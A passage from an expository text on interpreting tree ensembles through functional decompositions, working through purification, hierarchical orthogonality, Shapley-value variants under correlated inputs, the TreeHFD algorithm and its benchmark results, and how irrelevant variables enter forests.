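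The usual convention for separating the effects requires each one to average to zero over each of its variables, whatever the values of its other variables. A pair effect then contains nothing that a main effect could express. Bénard notes that the convention also makes a higher-order effect zero whenever lower-order effects are enough to reproduce the model, so the decomposition contains no unnecessary interactions.

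### Why depth limits the order

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, start from the observation that an ensemble is a sum over leaves as well as a sum over trees. If $v_m$ is the value of leaf $m$, multiplied by the weight of its tree, and $S_m$ is the set of variables on the path to that leaf, then

$$f(x) = \sum_m v_m \prod_{j \in S_m} \mathbf{1}\left[\,l_{mj} \le x_j < u_{mj}\right].$$

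The product equals 1 if the case satisfies every condition on the path and 0 otherwise. Each term therefore depends only on the variables in $S_m$, and a path with at most $d$ questions involves at most $d$ variables. A sum of one-split trees can be drawn as one curve per variable, and a sum of depth-two trees as curves and heatmaps.

A tree's depth is only an upper limit on its interaction order. A tree with six questions, all about area, is still a function of area alone. In a tree of depth two, a leaf reached after one question uses only one variable, like the leaf for small flats in the three-leaf rent tree. But the default forest on 1,000 cases has paths of roughly eight questions, so with enough variables its effects can easily involve seven or eight of them at once.

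### Converting an ensemble step by step

An invented ensemble of three trees shows how the conversion works. It has two variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either low or high.

- Tree A splits on $x_1$ and predicts 0 if it is low and 4 if it is high.
- Tree B splits on $x_2$ and predicts 0 if it is low and 2 if it is high.
- Tree C splits on $x_1$ first and predicts 1 if it is low. If $x_1$ is high, it splits on $x_2$ and predicts 1 if that is low and 5 if that is high.

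The ensemble adds up the three predictions:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| $x_1$ high | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |

In the collecting step, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues groups the seven leaves by the variables on their paths. Both leaves of tree A and the leaf of tree C for low $x_1$ use only $x_1$. The two leaves of tree B use only $x_2$. The other two leaves of tree C use both variables.

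Adding up the leaves in each group then gives one table per group. The table for $x_1$ has the values 1 (low) and 4 (high), and the one for $x_2$ has 0 and 2. The table for the pair has 1 where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ low, 5 where both are high, and 0 elsewhere.

These tables already reproduce every prediction, but their values depend partly on which feature tree C happened to split on first. If it had split on $x_2$ first, its predictions would be the same, but its short leaf would belong to $x_2$. The table for $x_1$ would then have the values 0 and 4 instead of 1 and 4, and the table for $x_2$ would have 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 2.

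**Purifying.** The last step removes this ambiguity with a method from Lengerich and colleagues, which moves averages out of the larger tables and into the smaller ones. With equal weight on all four cells, it goes as follows:

1. In the pair table, the row for low $x_1$ averages 0 and the row for high $x_1$ averages 3. Subtracting these averages leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −2 and 2 in the second. Adding them to the table for $x_1$ changes it from 1 and 4 to 1 and 7.
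2. The columns of the pair table now average −1 for low $x_2$ and 1 for high $x_2$. Subtracting these leaves 1 and −1 in the first row and −1 and 1 in the second. The table for $x_2$ changes from 0 and 2 to −1 and 3.
3. The table for $x_1$ averages 4 and the table for $x_2$ averages 1. Moving both averages into the constant makes it 5.

The result is the same whichever variable tree C splits on first:

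| Effect | Values |
|---|---|
| Constant | 5 |
| $x_1$ | −3 if low, +3 if high |
| $x_2$ | −2 if low, +2 if high |
| Pair | +1 if both are low or both are high, −1 otherwise |

If both variables are high, the prediction is 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11, as before. One pass is enough when all cells have equal weight. With unequal weights, the algorithm uses weighted averages and may have to repeat the first two steps, although Lengerich and colleagues found that most of the change happens in the first few rounds. Choosing the weights becomes a problem when inputs are correlated, which the next section covers.

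### What the purified picture hides

Tree C adds a bonus of 4 if both variables are high, yet its purified pair effect is only plus or minus 1. The rest of the bonus is in the constant and the main effects, because a high $x_1$ raises the prediction on average. Lengerich and colleagues show that an "or" rule, which adds a bonus if at least one variable is high, has a pair effect of the same size and the opposite sign. The difference between "and" and "or" is therefore spread over several parts of the decomposition.

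This can make a simple rule harder to see. The three-leaf tree of the rents uses distance only for large flats, with a cut at 2.5 km. A third of the small flats and a third of the large ones are within 2.5 km, so area and distance are independent at these cuts. Weighting the cells by the six flats gives a constant of 9 and these effects:

| Flat | Area | Distance | Pair | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
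| Small, near | −3 | +1 | −1 | 6 |
| Small, far | −3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 6 |
| Large, near | +3 | +1 | +1 | 14 |
| Large, far | +3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 11 |

A reader of the decomposition can tell that distance doesn't matter for small flats only by noticing that the distance effect and the pair effect cancel in the first two rows. The easy fix is to draw one heatmap that combines the area, distance and pair effects. This works well for a single pair, but if distance also interacts with the age of the building, no single heatmap shows everything about distance.

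The table also shows where flat E's Shapley values came from. According to Yang and colleagues, a variable's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it is part of: half of each pair effect, a third of each three-way effect, and so on. Flat E is large and near the centre, so the value for area is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and the value for distance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

### When an ensemble is easier to read than one tree

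Suppose ten yes-or-no features, such as a balcony or a lift, each change the rent by a fixed amount. Ten one-split trees, with 20 leaves in total, represent this exactly, and a reader needs only a list of the ten amounts. A single tree needs 1,024 leaves to be exact, because every feature changes the rent and so every path must test all ten.

The problem also arises with fewer variables. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (Tan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an outcome that is 1 if $x_1$ is positive, plus 1 if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both positive. Two trees can represent this sum, one with a single split and the other with two. A single tree needs at least five splits, because it has to repeat the tree for $x_2$ and $x_3$ on both sides of the split on $x_1$. In general, if several trees use different variables, one tree that equals their sum needs about as many leaves as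 the product of their leaf counts.

So many leaves also make the tree harder to fit, since each leaf has fewer cases to average. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out how much accuracy is lost. They assume that the true relation is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of $s$ variables, and prove that the expected squared error of a single tree shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$ as the number of cases $n$ grows. With the best methods for additive relations, the error shrinks at the rate $n^{-2/3}$ for large $n$, however many variables matter, although it is still proportional to $s$.

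A rough calculation shows where these exponents come from. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1 and a tree cuts each of the $s$ relevant variables into $k$ intervals.

- The true curves still vary a little inside each leaf, which adds a squared error of about $s/k^2$.
- There are $k^s$ leaves with about $n/k^s$ cases each, so noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error of about $\sigma^2 k^s/n$.
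- Larger $k$ reduces the first error and increases the second. The best compromise has $k$ proportional to $n^{1/(s+2)}$, which gives a total error proportional to $n^{-2/(s+2)}$.

A method that estimates one curve per variable fits $k$ steps per curve, each from about $n/k$ cases. Its noise error is only about $s\sigma^2k/n$, and the same compromise gives an error of order $n^{-2/3}$.

At these rates, the additive method needs about 2.8 times as many cases to halve the error. The single tree needs 64 times as many with ten relevant variables and 2,048 times as many with twenty.

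The bound arises because a tree predicts from the cases in one leaf only, so what it learns about balconies from small flats doesn't improve its predictions for large ones. Greedy fitting isn't the cause, since the bound applies even if someone who knows the true relation chooses the cuts. This limits Rudin's argument that optimised trees can recover what CART loses, because they may find better cuts but still average within leaves.

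The proof assumes "honest" trees, which use one sample to choose the cuts and another to compute the averages. Ordinary CART uses the same cases for both. Tan, Agarwal and Yu therefore ran simulations with 50 recorded variables, of which 10 or 20 mattered. Honest CART trees came close to the predicted rates, while ordinary CART trees had larger errors that shrank about as slowly. With more data, random forests improved markedly faster than either kind of tree, but still more slowly than the best additive methods.

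Sums of trees can do better if each tree handles its own part of the relation. Tan, Singh and colleagues consider relations made up of separate blocks of variables, with interactions within blocks but not across them. If the blocks are independent and the largest has $b$ variables, some sum of trees achieves an error that shrinks like $n^{-2/(b+2)}$. The rate therefore depends on the size of the largest block, which is also the highest possible interaction order, and not on the total number of relevant variables. This result takes the best tree structures as given, so it doesn't guarantee that boosting or any other algorithm finds them.

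An ensemble is easier to read than a single tree when the relation is additive, but a single tree is still easier when the relation is a chain of conditions, such as the rule for small and large flats.

### How many pictures

An ensemble of low order can still have too many effects to look at. With $p$ variables there are $p$ possible main effects and $p(p-1)/2$ possible pairs, so a depth-two ensemble has at most $p(p+1)/2$ effects. Depth three can add as many as $p(p-1)(p-2)/6$ three-way effects.

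| Variables | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | No limit on depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 50 | 1,275 | 20,875 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 166,750 | about $10^{30}$ |

Boosted models can come very close to these maximums. Yang and colleagues simulated data with ten variables from a formula that contains only one interaction. Over ten repetitions, their depth-two models used an average of 44.9 of the 45 possible pairs. Nearly all of these heatmaps showed chance patterns in the sample, and the researchers could later remove them without losing accuracy. Lucchese and colleagues warn that many curves and pair effects overwhelm the reader, and they let the analyst choose how many to include.

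Depth three is about the limit in practice, partly because a reader has to look at a three-way effect in slices. In a model of bicycle rentals by Yang and colleagues, the strongest three-way effect involves season, day of the week and felt temperature. In one season, the effect rises with temperature on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and falls on Saturdays. Showing the whole effect takes a separate temperature curve for each of the 28 combinations of season and day of the week. Adding a fourth variable with ten levels would raise that to 280 curves.

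Computation also becomes difficult at about the same point. Purification needs a value for every cell of the grid. With 50 cuts per variable, a pair has 2,601 cells, a three-way effect has 132,651, and a four-way effect has almost 7 million. Twenty variables have 4,845 possible four-way effects. Yang and colleagues found purification with four or more variables difficult and sometimes impossible, so they restricted their method to depth three. Bénard's algorithm decomposes each tree on its own cuts before adding up the results, which keeps the grids smaller but doesn't make the effects easier to read.

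The amount a reader misses by stopping at pairs varies a lot. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports that main effects and pair effects together reproduced the predictions of four kinds of model with an $R^2$ above 0.8 on every data set tested (1 would be perfect agreement). *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) covers 35 regression tasks, using boosted models that aren't made of plain trees. In the median task, main effects accounted for 95% of the variance of the predictions, pairs for 5.7% and all higher orders for 0.8%.

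But a small share of the variance can matter a great deal for accuracy. Dropping the higher orders raised the prediction error by a median of 4.1%, and by between 252% and 1,981% on four tasks. Increases this large can happen when the full model is very accurate. If its squared error is 0.1% of the variance of the outcome, removing effects that carry 1% of that variance makes the squared error about eleven times as large. Curves and heatmaps are therefore most likely to be enough when the outcome is noisy, because the full model's error is already large. An analyst can check this by comparing the errors of the full and truncated models on new cases.

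### Checking guarantees on an additive ensemble

Sufficient reasons are hard to check for tree ensembles in general, but simple to check for purely additive ones. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) describes a check that adds the contributions of the fixed inputs to the worst possible contribution of every other input. If the total stays on the same side of the threshold as the original prediction, the fixed inputs guarantee that prediction.

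Suppose the boosted rent model also has a tree for balconies, which adds 0.5 for a flat with a balcony and subtracts 0.5 for one without. A large flat near the centre with a balcony then has a predicted rent of 9 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 13.5, or 1,350 euros. A landlord wants to know which of the flat's features guarantee a prediction above 1,100 euros. With only the area fixed, the worst case is 9 + 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 10.5, or 1,050 euros, which is too low. With area and distance fixed, the worst case is 9 + 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 12.5, or 1,250 euros, so these two features are a sufficient reason.

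The smallest sufficient reason is just as easy to find. For each feature, the algorithm computes how much the prediction could fall if that feature changed: 6 for area, 2 for distance and 1 for the balcony. It then fixes the features one by one, starting with the largest drop, until the worst case is above the threshold. This problem is NP-complete for single decision trees, so it is easier for a computer to solve for an additive ensemble of any size than for one tree.

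*Additive Models Explained* nevertheless lists the check as hard for additive models made of boosted trees if the inputs are continuous. That can't be right for trees with ordinary threshold questions. The curve for each variable changes only at its cuts, so an algorithm can find the worst value by trying one point on each step. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, do essentially this to check whether small errors in the inputs could change the class. For $T$ one-split trees, their exact check takes time proportional to $T \log T$.

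For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein can add up the worst case of each tree, but this only gives a bound. For example, one tree might subtract 2 if $x_1$ is low and another might subtract 2 if $x_1$ is high. Their worst cases add up to −4, although no single input can lose more than 2. Additive ensembles avoid this problem because the algorithm first merges all trees that use the same variable.

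Some questions remain hard even for additive ensembles:

- Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz show that computing what share of all cases keeps the class is #P-complete. It becomes manageable if the model's values are rounded, for example to whole euros, because an algorithm can then go through the variables one at a time and count how many combinations lead to each total.
- *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that the worst-case check becomes NP-complete if the changes to the inputs share a joint budget. The algorithm then has to decide how to divide the budget among the variables and can't treat each one separately.

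The easy check also stops working at depth two, where a reader can still draw the whole model. Finding the worst case now means choosing a value of $x_1$ that suits its heatmaps with $x_2$, $x_3$ and all the other variables at once. Suppose each variable assigns one person to one of two groups, and a pair effect subtracts 1 whenever two people who know each other are in different groups. The lowest possible prediction then gives the largest number of acquainted pairs that can be separated, and finding that number is a classic NP-hard problem. Every heatmap in this ensemble has only four cells, so a reader can work out any prediction by hand, but no fast way to find the lowest one is known, even with a computer.

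## Correlated inputs and competing pictures of the same forest

To purify the three-tree ensemble, the algorithm gave all four cells equal weight. Yang and colleagues note that such plain averages assume independent inputs spread evenly over their range. Real inputs rarely meet these assumptions. Large flats tend to have more bathrooms, for example, and tiny flats with three bathrooms hardly exist. With such data, the size of a variable's effect depends on how much weight each combination is given. Lengerich and colleagues found that some effects in trained models before purification contradicted the same effects afterward, and they stress the need to specify the data distribution before interpreting any effect.

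### Two sizes for one effect

Suppose the ensemble's four predictions stay the same, but 40% of cases are in each cell where the variables match and 10% in each cell where they don't:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 1 (40% of cases) | 3 (10%) |
| $x_1$ high | 5 (10%) | 11 (40%) |

Each variable is still high in half of all cases. The average change in the prediction when $x_1$ goes from low to high now has two plausible values:

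- If $x_2$ keeps its overall distribution, the average prediction goes from (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to (5 + 11)/2 = 8, a rise of 6.
- If $x_2$ moves along with $x_1$ as it does in the data, the average goes from 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 11 = 9.8, a rise of 8.4.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Say $x_1$ is the size of a flat and $x_2$ the number of bathrooms. The 6 is the average change in the model's prediction when the size in its input changes and the number of bathrooms stays fixed. The 8.4 is the difference between the average predictions for large and small flats as they occur in the data. An analyst needs the 6 to understand how the model uses size, and the 8.4 to guess a prediction from size alone. Neither is necessarily the extra rent a landlord would get by extending a flat, because size may predict rent for reasons that an extension doesn't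 change.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

Bénard credits the statisticians Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) with extending Hoeffding's decomposition to dependent inputs. Their rule, hierarchical orthogonality, requires every effect $f_J$ of a set of variables $J$ to average to zero among cases that share the same values of any smaller set $I$ within it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_J(X_J) \mid X_I\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } I \subsetneq J.$$

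Each effect is then uncorrelated with any effect that involves only some of its variables, hence the name. The main effects of two correlated variables may still be correlated.

The pair effect must average to zero in each row and column of the four cells, weighted by the number of cases. Mismatched cells have a quarter as many cases as matching ones, so their values must be four times as large, with the opposite sign. Only one such table, with +0.4 in the matching cells and −1.6 in the others, leaves a remainder that can be written as a constant plus two main effects. The constant is 5.6, the effect of $x_1$ is −3 when it is low and +3 when it is high, and the effect of $x_2$ is −2 when it is low and +2 when it is high. When both variables are high, the prediction is 5.6 + 3 + 2 + 0.4 = 11, which is the correct value.

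The main effect of $x_1$ contributes 6 of the 8.4. The other 2.4 comes from $x_2$, whose effect averages −1.2 among cases with low $x_1$ and +1.2 among cases with high $x_1$. The pair effect contributes nothing because it averages to zero in each row.

This 6 equals the earlier one only because the weights are symmetrical. If 50% of cases were low on both variables, 30% were high on both and 10% fell in each mismatched cell, the main effect of $x_1$ would span about 5.9, while keeping the distribution of $x_2$ fixed would give a span of 5.6.

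*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the decomposition when inputs have a limited number of categories. The formula builds each interaction from terms equal to +1 or −1 divided by the probability of the combination. Here the pair effect is 0.16/0.4 = 0.4 in the matching cells and −0.16/0.1 = −1.6 in the others. Weighting by the probabilities cancels the denominators, so every row and column adds up to 0.16 − 0.16 = 0.

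*Generalized Functional ANOVA* extends this idea to continuous inputs by dividing polynomials that average to zero by the density of the data. It proves that every model with finite variance has exactly one such decomposition, which can be represented stably using these quotients. The proof assumes that the inputs fill a box and that their density stays between two positive limits throughout it.

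Correlation also makes interactions look smaller. The variance of the pair effect is 1 when the four cells have equal weights, 0.64 when each matching cell holds 40% of cases and each mismatched cell holds 10%, and about 0.08 when those shares are 49% and 1%. The ensemble makes the same four predictions in all three cases, so a finding that an ensemble has only weak interactions partly reflects how its data are distributed.

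### The pictures implied by Shapley values

To compute Shapley values, an analyst has to decide what the model predicts when only some inputs are known. The two usual choices correspond to the 6 and the 8.4. Interventional Shapley values hold the known inputs fixed and draw the others from their overall distribution. Observational Shapley values average over cases that share the known inputs.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that each such choice implies a complete functional decomposition, and that every decomposition corresponds to such a choice. If $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the inputs in $S$ are known, the effects are

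$$f_j = v(j) - v(\emptyset), \qquad f_{jk} = v(j,k) - v(j) - v(k) + v(\emptyset),$$

and so on for higher orders. For the four cells, the three rules give:

| Effect | Hierarchical | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| $x_1$ low / high | −3 / +3 | −3.6 / +2.4 | −4.2 / +4.2 |
| $x_2$ low / high | −2 / +2 | −2.6 / +1.4 | −3.8 / +3.8 |
| Pair, both low | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.4 |
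| Pair, only $x_1$ high | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Pair, only $x_2$ high | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| Pair, both high | +0.4 | +1.6 | −2.6 |

Every column adds up to the same four predictions, but a reader would describe the interaction differently from each one. The ensemble adds a bonus of 4 when both variables are high, yet the observational pair effect is lowest there. Each observational main effect includes part of the other variable's contribution, and the pair effect corrects for this double counting.

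Some of these differences don't appear in the Shapley values. For a case with both variables high, the value for $x_1$ is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 under the hierarchical rule and 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 under the interventional one. Bordt and von Luxburg note more generally that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model consists of main effects or complicated interactions.

The main objection to the observational picture is that it gives effects to variables the model never uses. Suppose a model predicts 10 if $x_1$ is high and 0 otherwise. With the same correlated data, the average prediction is 8 when $x_2$ is high and 2 otherwise, so the observational picture gives $x_2$ a main effect of plus or minus 3, while the other two rules give it zero. Bordt and von Luxburg also show that interventional Shapley values recover the curves of a purely additive model however strongly its inputs depend on each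 other, whereas observational Shapley values are guaranteed to do so only when the inputs are independent.

The interventional picture has a different weakness because it uses predictions for combinations of inputs that may not exist. In a model of Californian house prices, it would combine the longitude of San Francisco with the latitude of San Diego, a point in the Pacific. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) objects that the model was never trained on such inputs. A tree still returns a value for them because its leaves extend into the empty regions, but no data support that value.

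Bénard presents the hierarchical rule as a way to avoid both problems, since it ignores unused variables and averages over the real distribution. It does avoid them for combinations far from the data, which get little or no weight, but it helps less with combinations that are merely rare. If the ensemble's prediction for high $x_1$ and low $x_2$ were 9 instead of 5, the effect of $x_1$ would rise from 6 to 8 under both the hierarchical and the interventional rule, although only a tenth of the cases have that combination. Under the observational rule, the effect would rise only from 8.4 to 9.2. Any method that separates two correlated variables has to rely on the cases that depart from the correlation, and if there are few of those, the result is uncertain.

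If both mismatched cells are empty, the hierarchical rule no longer gives a single answer. The only predictions left are 1 and 11, and an analyst could attribute the whole difference to $x_1$, to $x_2$ or to any mixture of the two. Ferrere and colleagues use a similar example and point out that every additive picture has this problem, because it comes from the data, not the method.

They also consider the case where just one of the four cells is empty, and prefer the simplest picture, which has no pair effect. If the cell with both variables high is empty, adding 4 when $x_1$ is high and 2 when $x_2$ is high reproduces the other three predictions exactly. But a reader who added both effects for a new case with both variables high would expect 7, while the ensemble predicts 11.

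### TreeHFD

The purification algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues needs to know the distribution of the inputs. Analysts usually have only a sample, and estimating a joint distribution from it is very hard with more than a few variables. Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, avoids this by working on one tree at a time:

1. Collect the tree's cuts on each variable and extend them across the whole space. The tree is constant in each cell of the resulting grid.
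2. List the effects the tree could contain, which are a main effect for each variable it uses and a pair effect for variables that appear on the same path. Higher orders are optional.
3. Assign an unknown value to each interval of each main effect and to each cell of each pair effect.
4. Run a sample of cases through the tree and find the values that best reproduce its predictions while satisfying hierarchical orthogonality.
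5. Fill cells that contain no cases with the value of the largest neighbouring cell that has some.
6. Repeat this for every tree and add up the effects that involve the same variables.

The fourth step minimises a sum of two penalties. For tree $T_\ell$ and candidate effects $\mu_J$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(T_\ell(X)-\sum_J \mu_J(X_J)\big)^2\Big] + \sum_J\sum_{j\in J}\sum_A \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_J(X_J)\,\mathbf{1}\{X_{J\setminus j}\in A\}\big]^2,$$

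where $A$ runs over the cells of the grid for the effect's other variables. The first penalty measures how far the effects are from the tree's predictions. The second measures how far each effect is from averaging to zero where it should. Both are quadratic in the unknown values, so this is a least-squares problem, and the algorithm needs only counts of cases per cell to set it up.

Bénard proves that the solution approaches the tree's unique decomposition as the sample grows, if the algorithm includes effects of every order up to the tree's depth. TreeHFD works tree by tree because a grid with the cuts of all trees would consist mostly of empty cells, but the summed effects then satisfy the orthogonality rule only approximately. Running time is proportional to the number of cases but can grow exponentially with depth. For deep forests, TreeHFD can therefore first drop all cuts below a chosen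 depth, and the result then describes the pruned forest.

### A test with six correlated variables

Bénard first tested the algorithm on simulated data for which the correct decompositions are known. There are six normally distributed variables with variance 1, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome is

$$Y = \sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \text{noise}.$$

The last two variables have no influence. Even so, the three rules give very different correct curves for this relation:

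| Variable | Hierarchical | Interventional | Observational (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $0.4(x^2-1)$ | −0.5 (flat) | $0.75(x^2-1)$ |
| $x_5$ | 0 | 0 | $0.5(x^2-1)$ |

The main effect of $x_2$ can be U-shaped even though the formula contains $x_2$ only in a product. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) explains that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if the variables are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. Here an extreme value of $x_2$ usually comes with a value of $x_1$ of the same sign, which makes the product positive, so a curve in $x_2$ alone can capture part of the product.

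Bénard fitted 100 boosted trees to 5,000 cases with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, and compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, the fast method for Shapley values built into XGBoost. These are the mean squared errors for some of the effects, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Effect | TreeHFD, against hierarchical | TreeSHAP, against hierarchical | TreeSHAP, against interventional | TreeSHAP, against observational |
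|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| $x_2$ | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| $x_5$ | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

TreeSHAP was mostly closer to the hierarchical picture than to either picture that Shapley values imply, but it doesn't seem to converge to the hierarchical one. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases, TreeHFD's total error fell from 0.55 to 0.14, while TreeSHAP's stayed at about 1.2. Someone who plots TreeSHAP values therefore can't say exactly which decomposition the plot shows. An analyst who wants the interventional picture can use the algorithm from *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), which estimated that picture's main effects with errors of at most 0.03 in the same simulation.

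TreeHFD was less accurate on a random forest, even with the trees limited to depth ten. The error for the pair $x_3$ and $x_4$ was 0.29, compared with 0.04 for the boosted model. Bénard attributes the larger error to the greedy way forests choose their cuts, one variable at a time. The good results below are for boosted trees and may not hold for forests.

### Nine real data sets

For the real data, Bénard decomposed XGBoost models into main effects and pair effects only. The last column shows how much of the variance of the ensemble's predictions these effects did not reproduce.

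| Data set | Cases | Variables | Outcome variance explained by the ensemble (%) | Left out by main and pair effects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 9,568 | 4 | 97 | 0.1 |
| Airfoil | 1,503 | 5 | 95 | 2 |
| Nutrition | 2,278 | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Bike sharing | 17,389 | 8 | 87 | 3 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 8 | 83 | 1 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 8 | 94 | 0.4 |
| Abalone | 4,176 | 9 | 50 | 1 |
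| Parkinson | 5,875 | 19 | 96 | 1 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 92 | 1 |

This is strong evidence that ordinary boosted trees on a few variables are much less opaque than people usually assume. An ensemble with four to nine variables needs at most 45 curves and heatmaps, and these reproduce nearly everything it predicts for typical cases.

The last column measures agreement with the ensemble's predictions, not with observed outcomes. The nutrition model explains only a fifth of the outcome variance, and Bénard notes that the decomposition inherits the model's overfitting. On the airfoil data, using only the curves and heatmaps would raise the unexplained outcome variance from 5% to about 7% if the part of the ensemble's predictions they miss is unrelated to the ensemble's errors.

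TreeSHAP and TreeHFD give different pictures of the housing model, where longitude and latitude are strongly related because California runs from north-west to south-east. Their interaction accounts for 16% of the variance of the predictions in the TreeSHAP picture and 4% in the TreeHFD picture. TreeHFD's curve for longitude has a clear price peak at San Francisco that TreeSHAP's barely shows, and TreeSHAP hides the lower prices in northern and eastern California in the interaction. For bike rentals, the two methods gave similar pictures, although TreeSHAP's was noisier.

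A model of the superconductivity data is harder to read than the 1% suggests, because 81 variables give up to 3,321 curves and heatmaps. No single pair effect in the TreeHFD decomposition reached 1% of the variance, so there is no obvious short list of heatmaps to read. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* reproduced the predictions of an XGBoost model of the same data with an $R^2$ of 0.86, using only the 81 main effects. On the housing data, its main and pair effects together also reached 0.86, although TreeHFD left out only 1%. The models may differ, but part of this gap probably comes from the ANOVA paper's estimation method, which fits smooth polynomials instead of the trees' own steps. The paper offers its estimator only as a proof of concept and doesn't analyse its statistical errors.

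### Sparse data and thousands of inputs

Ferrere and colleagues criticise TreeHFD for being limited to shallow trees and for assuming that every combination of inputs is possible. One of their data sets, on the board game Connect Four, has 42 variables with three values each, and its roughly 67,000 positions are a tiny fraction of the $3^{42}$ combinations. Bénard argues that every leaf of a tree contains at least one case, but the cells of TreeHFD's grid are smaller than the leaves and can be empty. TreeHFD still runs on such data because it fills the gaps from neighbouring cells, but its picture of the forest is no longer guaranteed to be the only one.

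Their own experiments also show that low-order effects don't always dominate, even when a model has few inputs. Main effects reproduced the predictions of a random forest for Connect Four with an $R^2$ of only 0.45. For a neural network that classifies poker hands, the $R^2$ was 0.003, even though there are just ten inputs, the rank and suit of five cards. A single card gives almost no information about whether a hand contains a pair or a flush.

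There is less evidence about thousands of variables. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) applied TreeHFD to between 73 and 4,751 inputs. Each input scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "on-ramps and off-ramps". They fitted boosted trees to these scores, computed only the main effects, kept the strongest few for each class of image and refitted the trees on those. With about ten phrases per class, the refitted model correctly classified 66.9% of the images on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 62.1% for a linear model of the same size.

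The algorithm can therefore handle thousands of inputs, but the readable result is a new and much smaller model. This result doesn't show that main effects and pairs, of which there would be about 11 million with 4,751 inputs, would reproduce the original ensemble. The smaller model also may not be unique, because all the scores for an image are computed from the same 768 numbers. With more than 768 phrases, some scores are exact combinations of others, and Bénard and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantees then no longer apply.

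## Many recorded variables, few that matter

The image model with 4,751 inputs became readable only after Bénard and colleagues had cut it down to about ten phrases per class. It would be convenient if ensembles did this by themselves, since trees choose which variables to split on. Whether they do depends on three different numbers:

- how many variables the data set records;
- how many of those the true relation depends on;
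- how many the fitted ensemble uses in at least one split.

A problem is sparse in principle if many variables are recorded but the true relationship depends on only a few. The fitted ensemble may still use nearly all the recorded variables, and a reader has to consider every variable it uses.

Suppose rents depend only on area, distance and the age of the building. Three curves and three heatmaps then show everything except a possible three-way effect. If the ensemble uses more variables, the number of possible heatmaps grows roughly with the square of their number:

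| Variables used | Possible pairs | Time to look at each pair for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 45 | 7.5 minutes |
| 295 | 43,365 | 120 hours |
| 15,000 | 112,492,500 | about 36 years |

A small ensemble can't contain all of these pairs. A tree of depth two has at most three splits and two pairs, so 500 such trees have at most 1,000 pairs, however many variables the data set records. A default forest of 500 trees grown on 1,000 cases has about 100,000 splits, and each split forms a pair with every earlier split on its path, about six on average. The forest therefore has over 500,000 pairs, counting repeats, which is enough to cover all the pairs of 295 variables several times over.

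### How irrelevant variables get into a forest

A random forest with the usual regression setting considers a random third of the variables at each split, so any given variable is unavailable at two-thirds of the splits. The tree then has to use another variable, often a proxy that predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with a variable that matters.

Suppose rent depends only on area, but the data also include ten good proxies for area, such as the number of rooms and the heating bill. If area gives the best split whenever it is available for the first split, and a proxy gives the next best, about 167 of 500 trees start with area, 328 with a proxy, and 6 with something unrelated. Area is still useful after a split on the number of rooms, so many trees use both on the same path. The forest then usually has a pair effect for rooms and area, although the true relationship is a single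 curve relating rent to area.

Boosting programs usually consider every variable at every split, which avoids this problem. They can still fit noise, as can any tree that splits small groups. For example, if a group has four flats with high rents and four with low ones, a variable set by a coin flip for each flat has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two kinds perfectly. The chance that at least one variable does so is 7.5% with 10 such variables and 90% with 295. With 15,000, about 117 will do so. The tree will choose any of these over a variable that really matters but gets only seven of the eight flats right.

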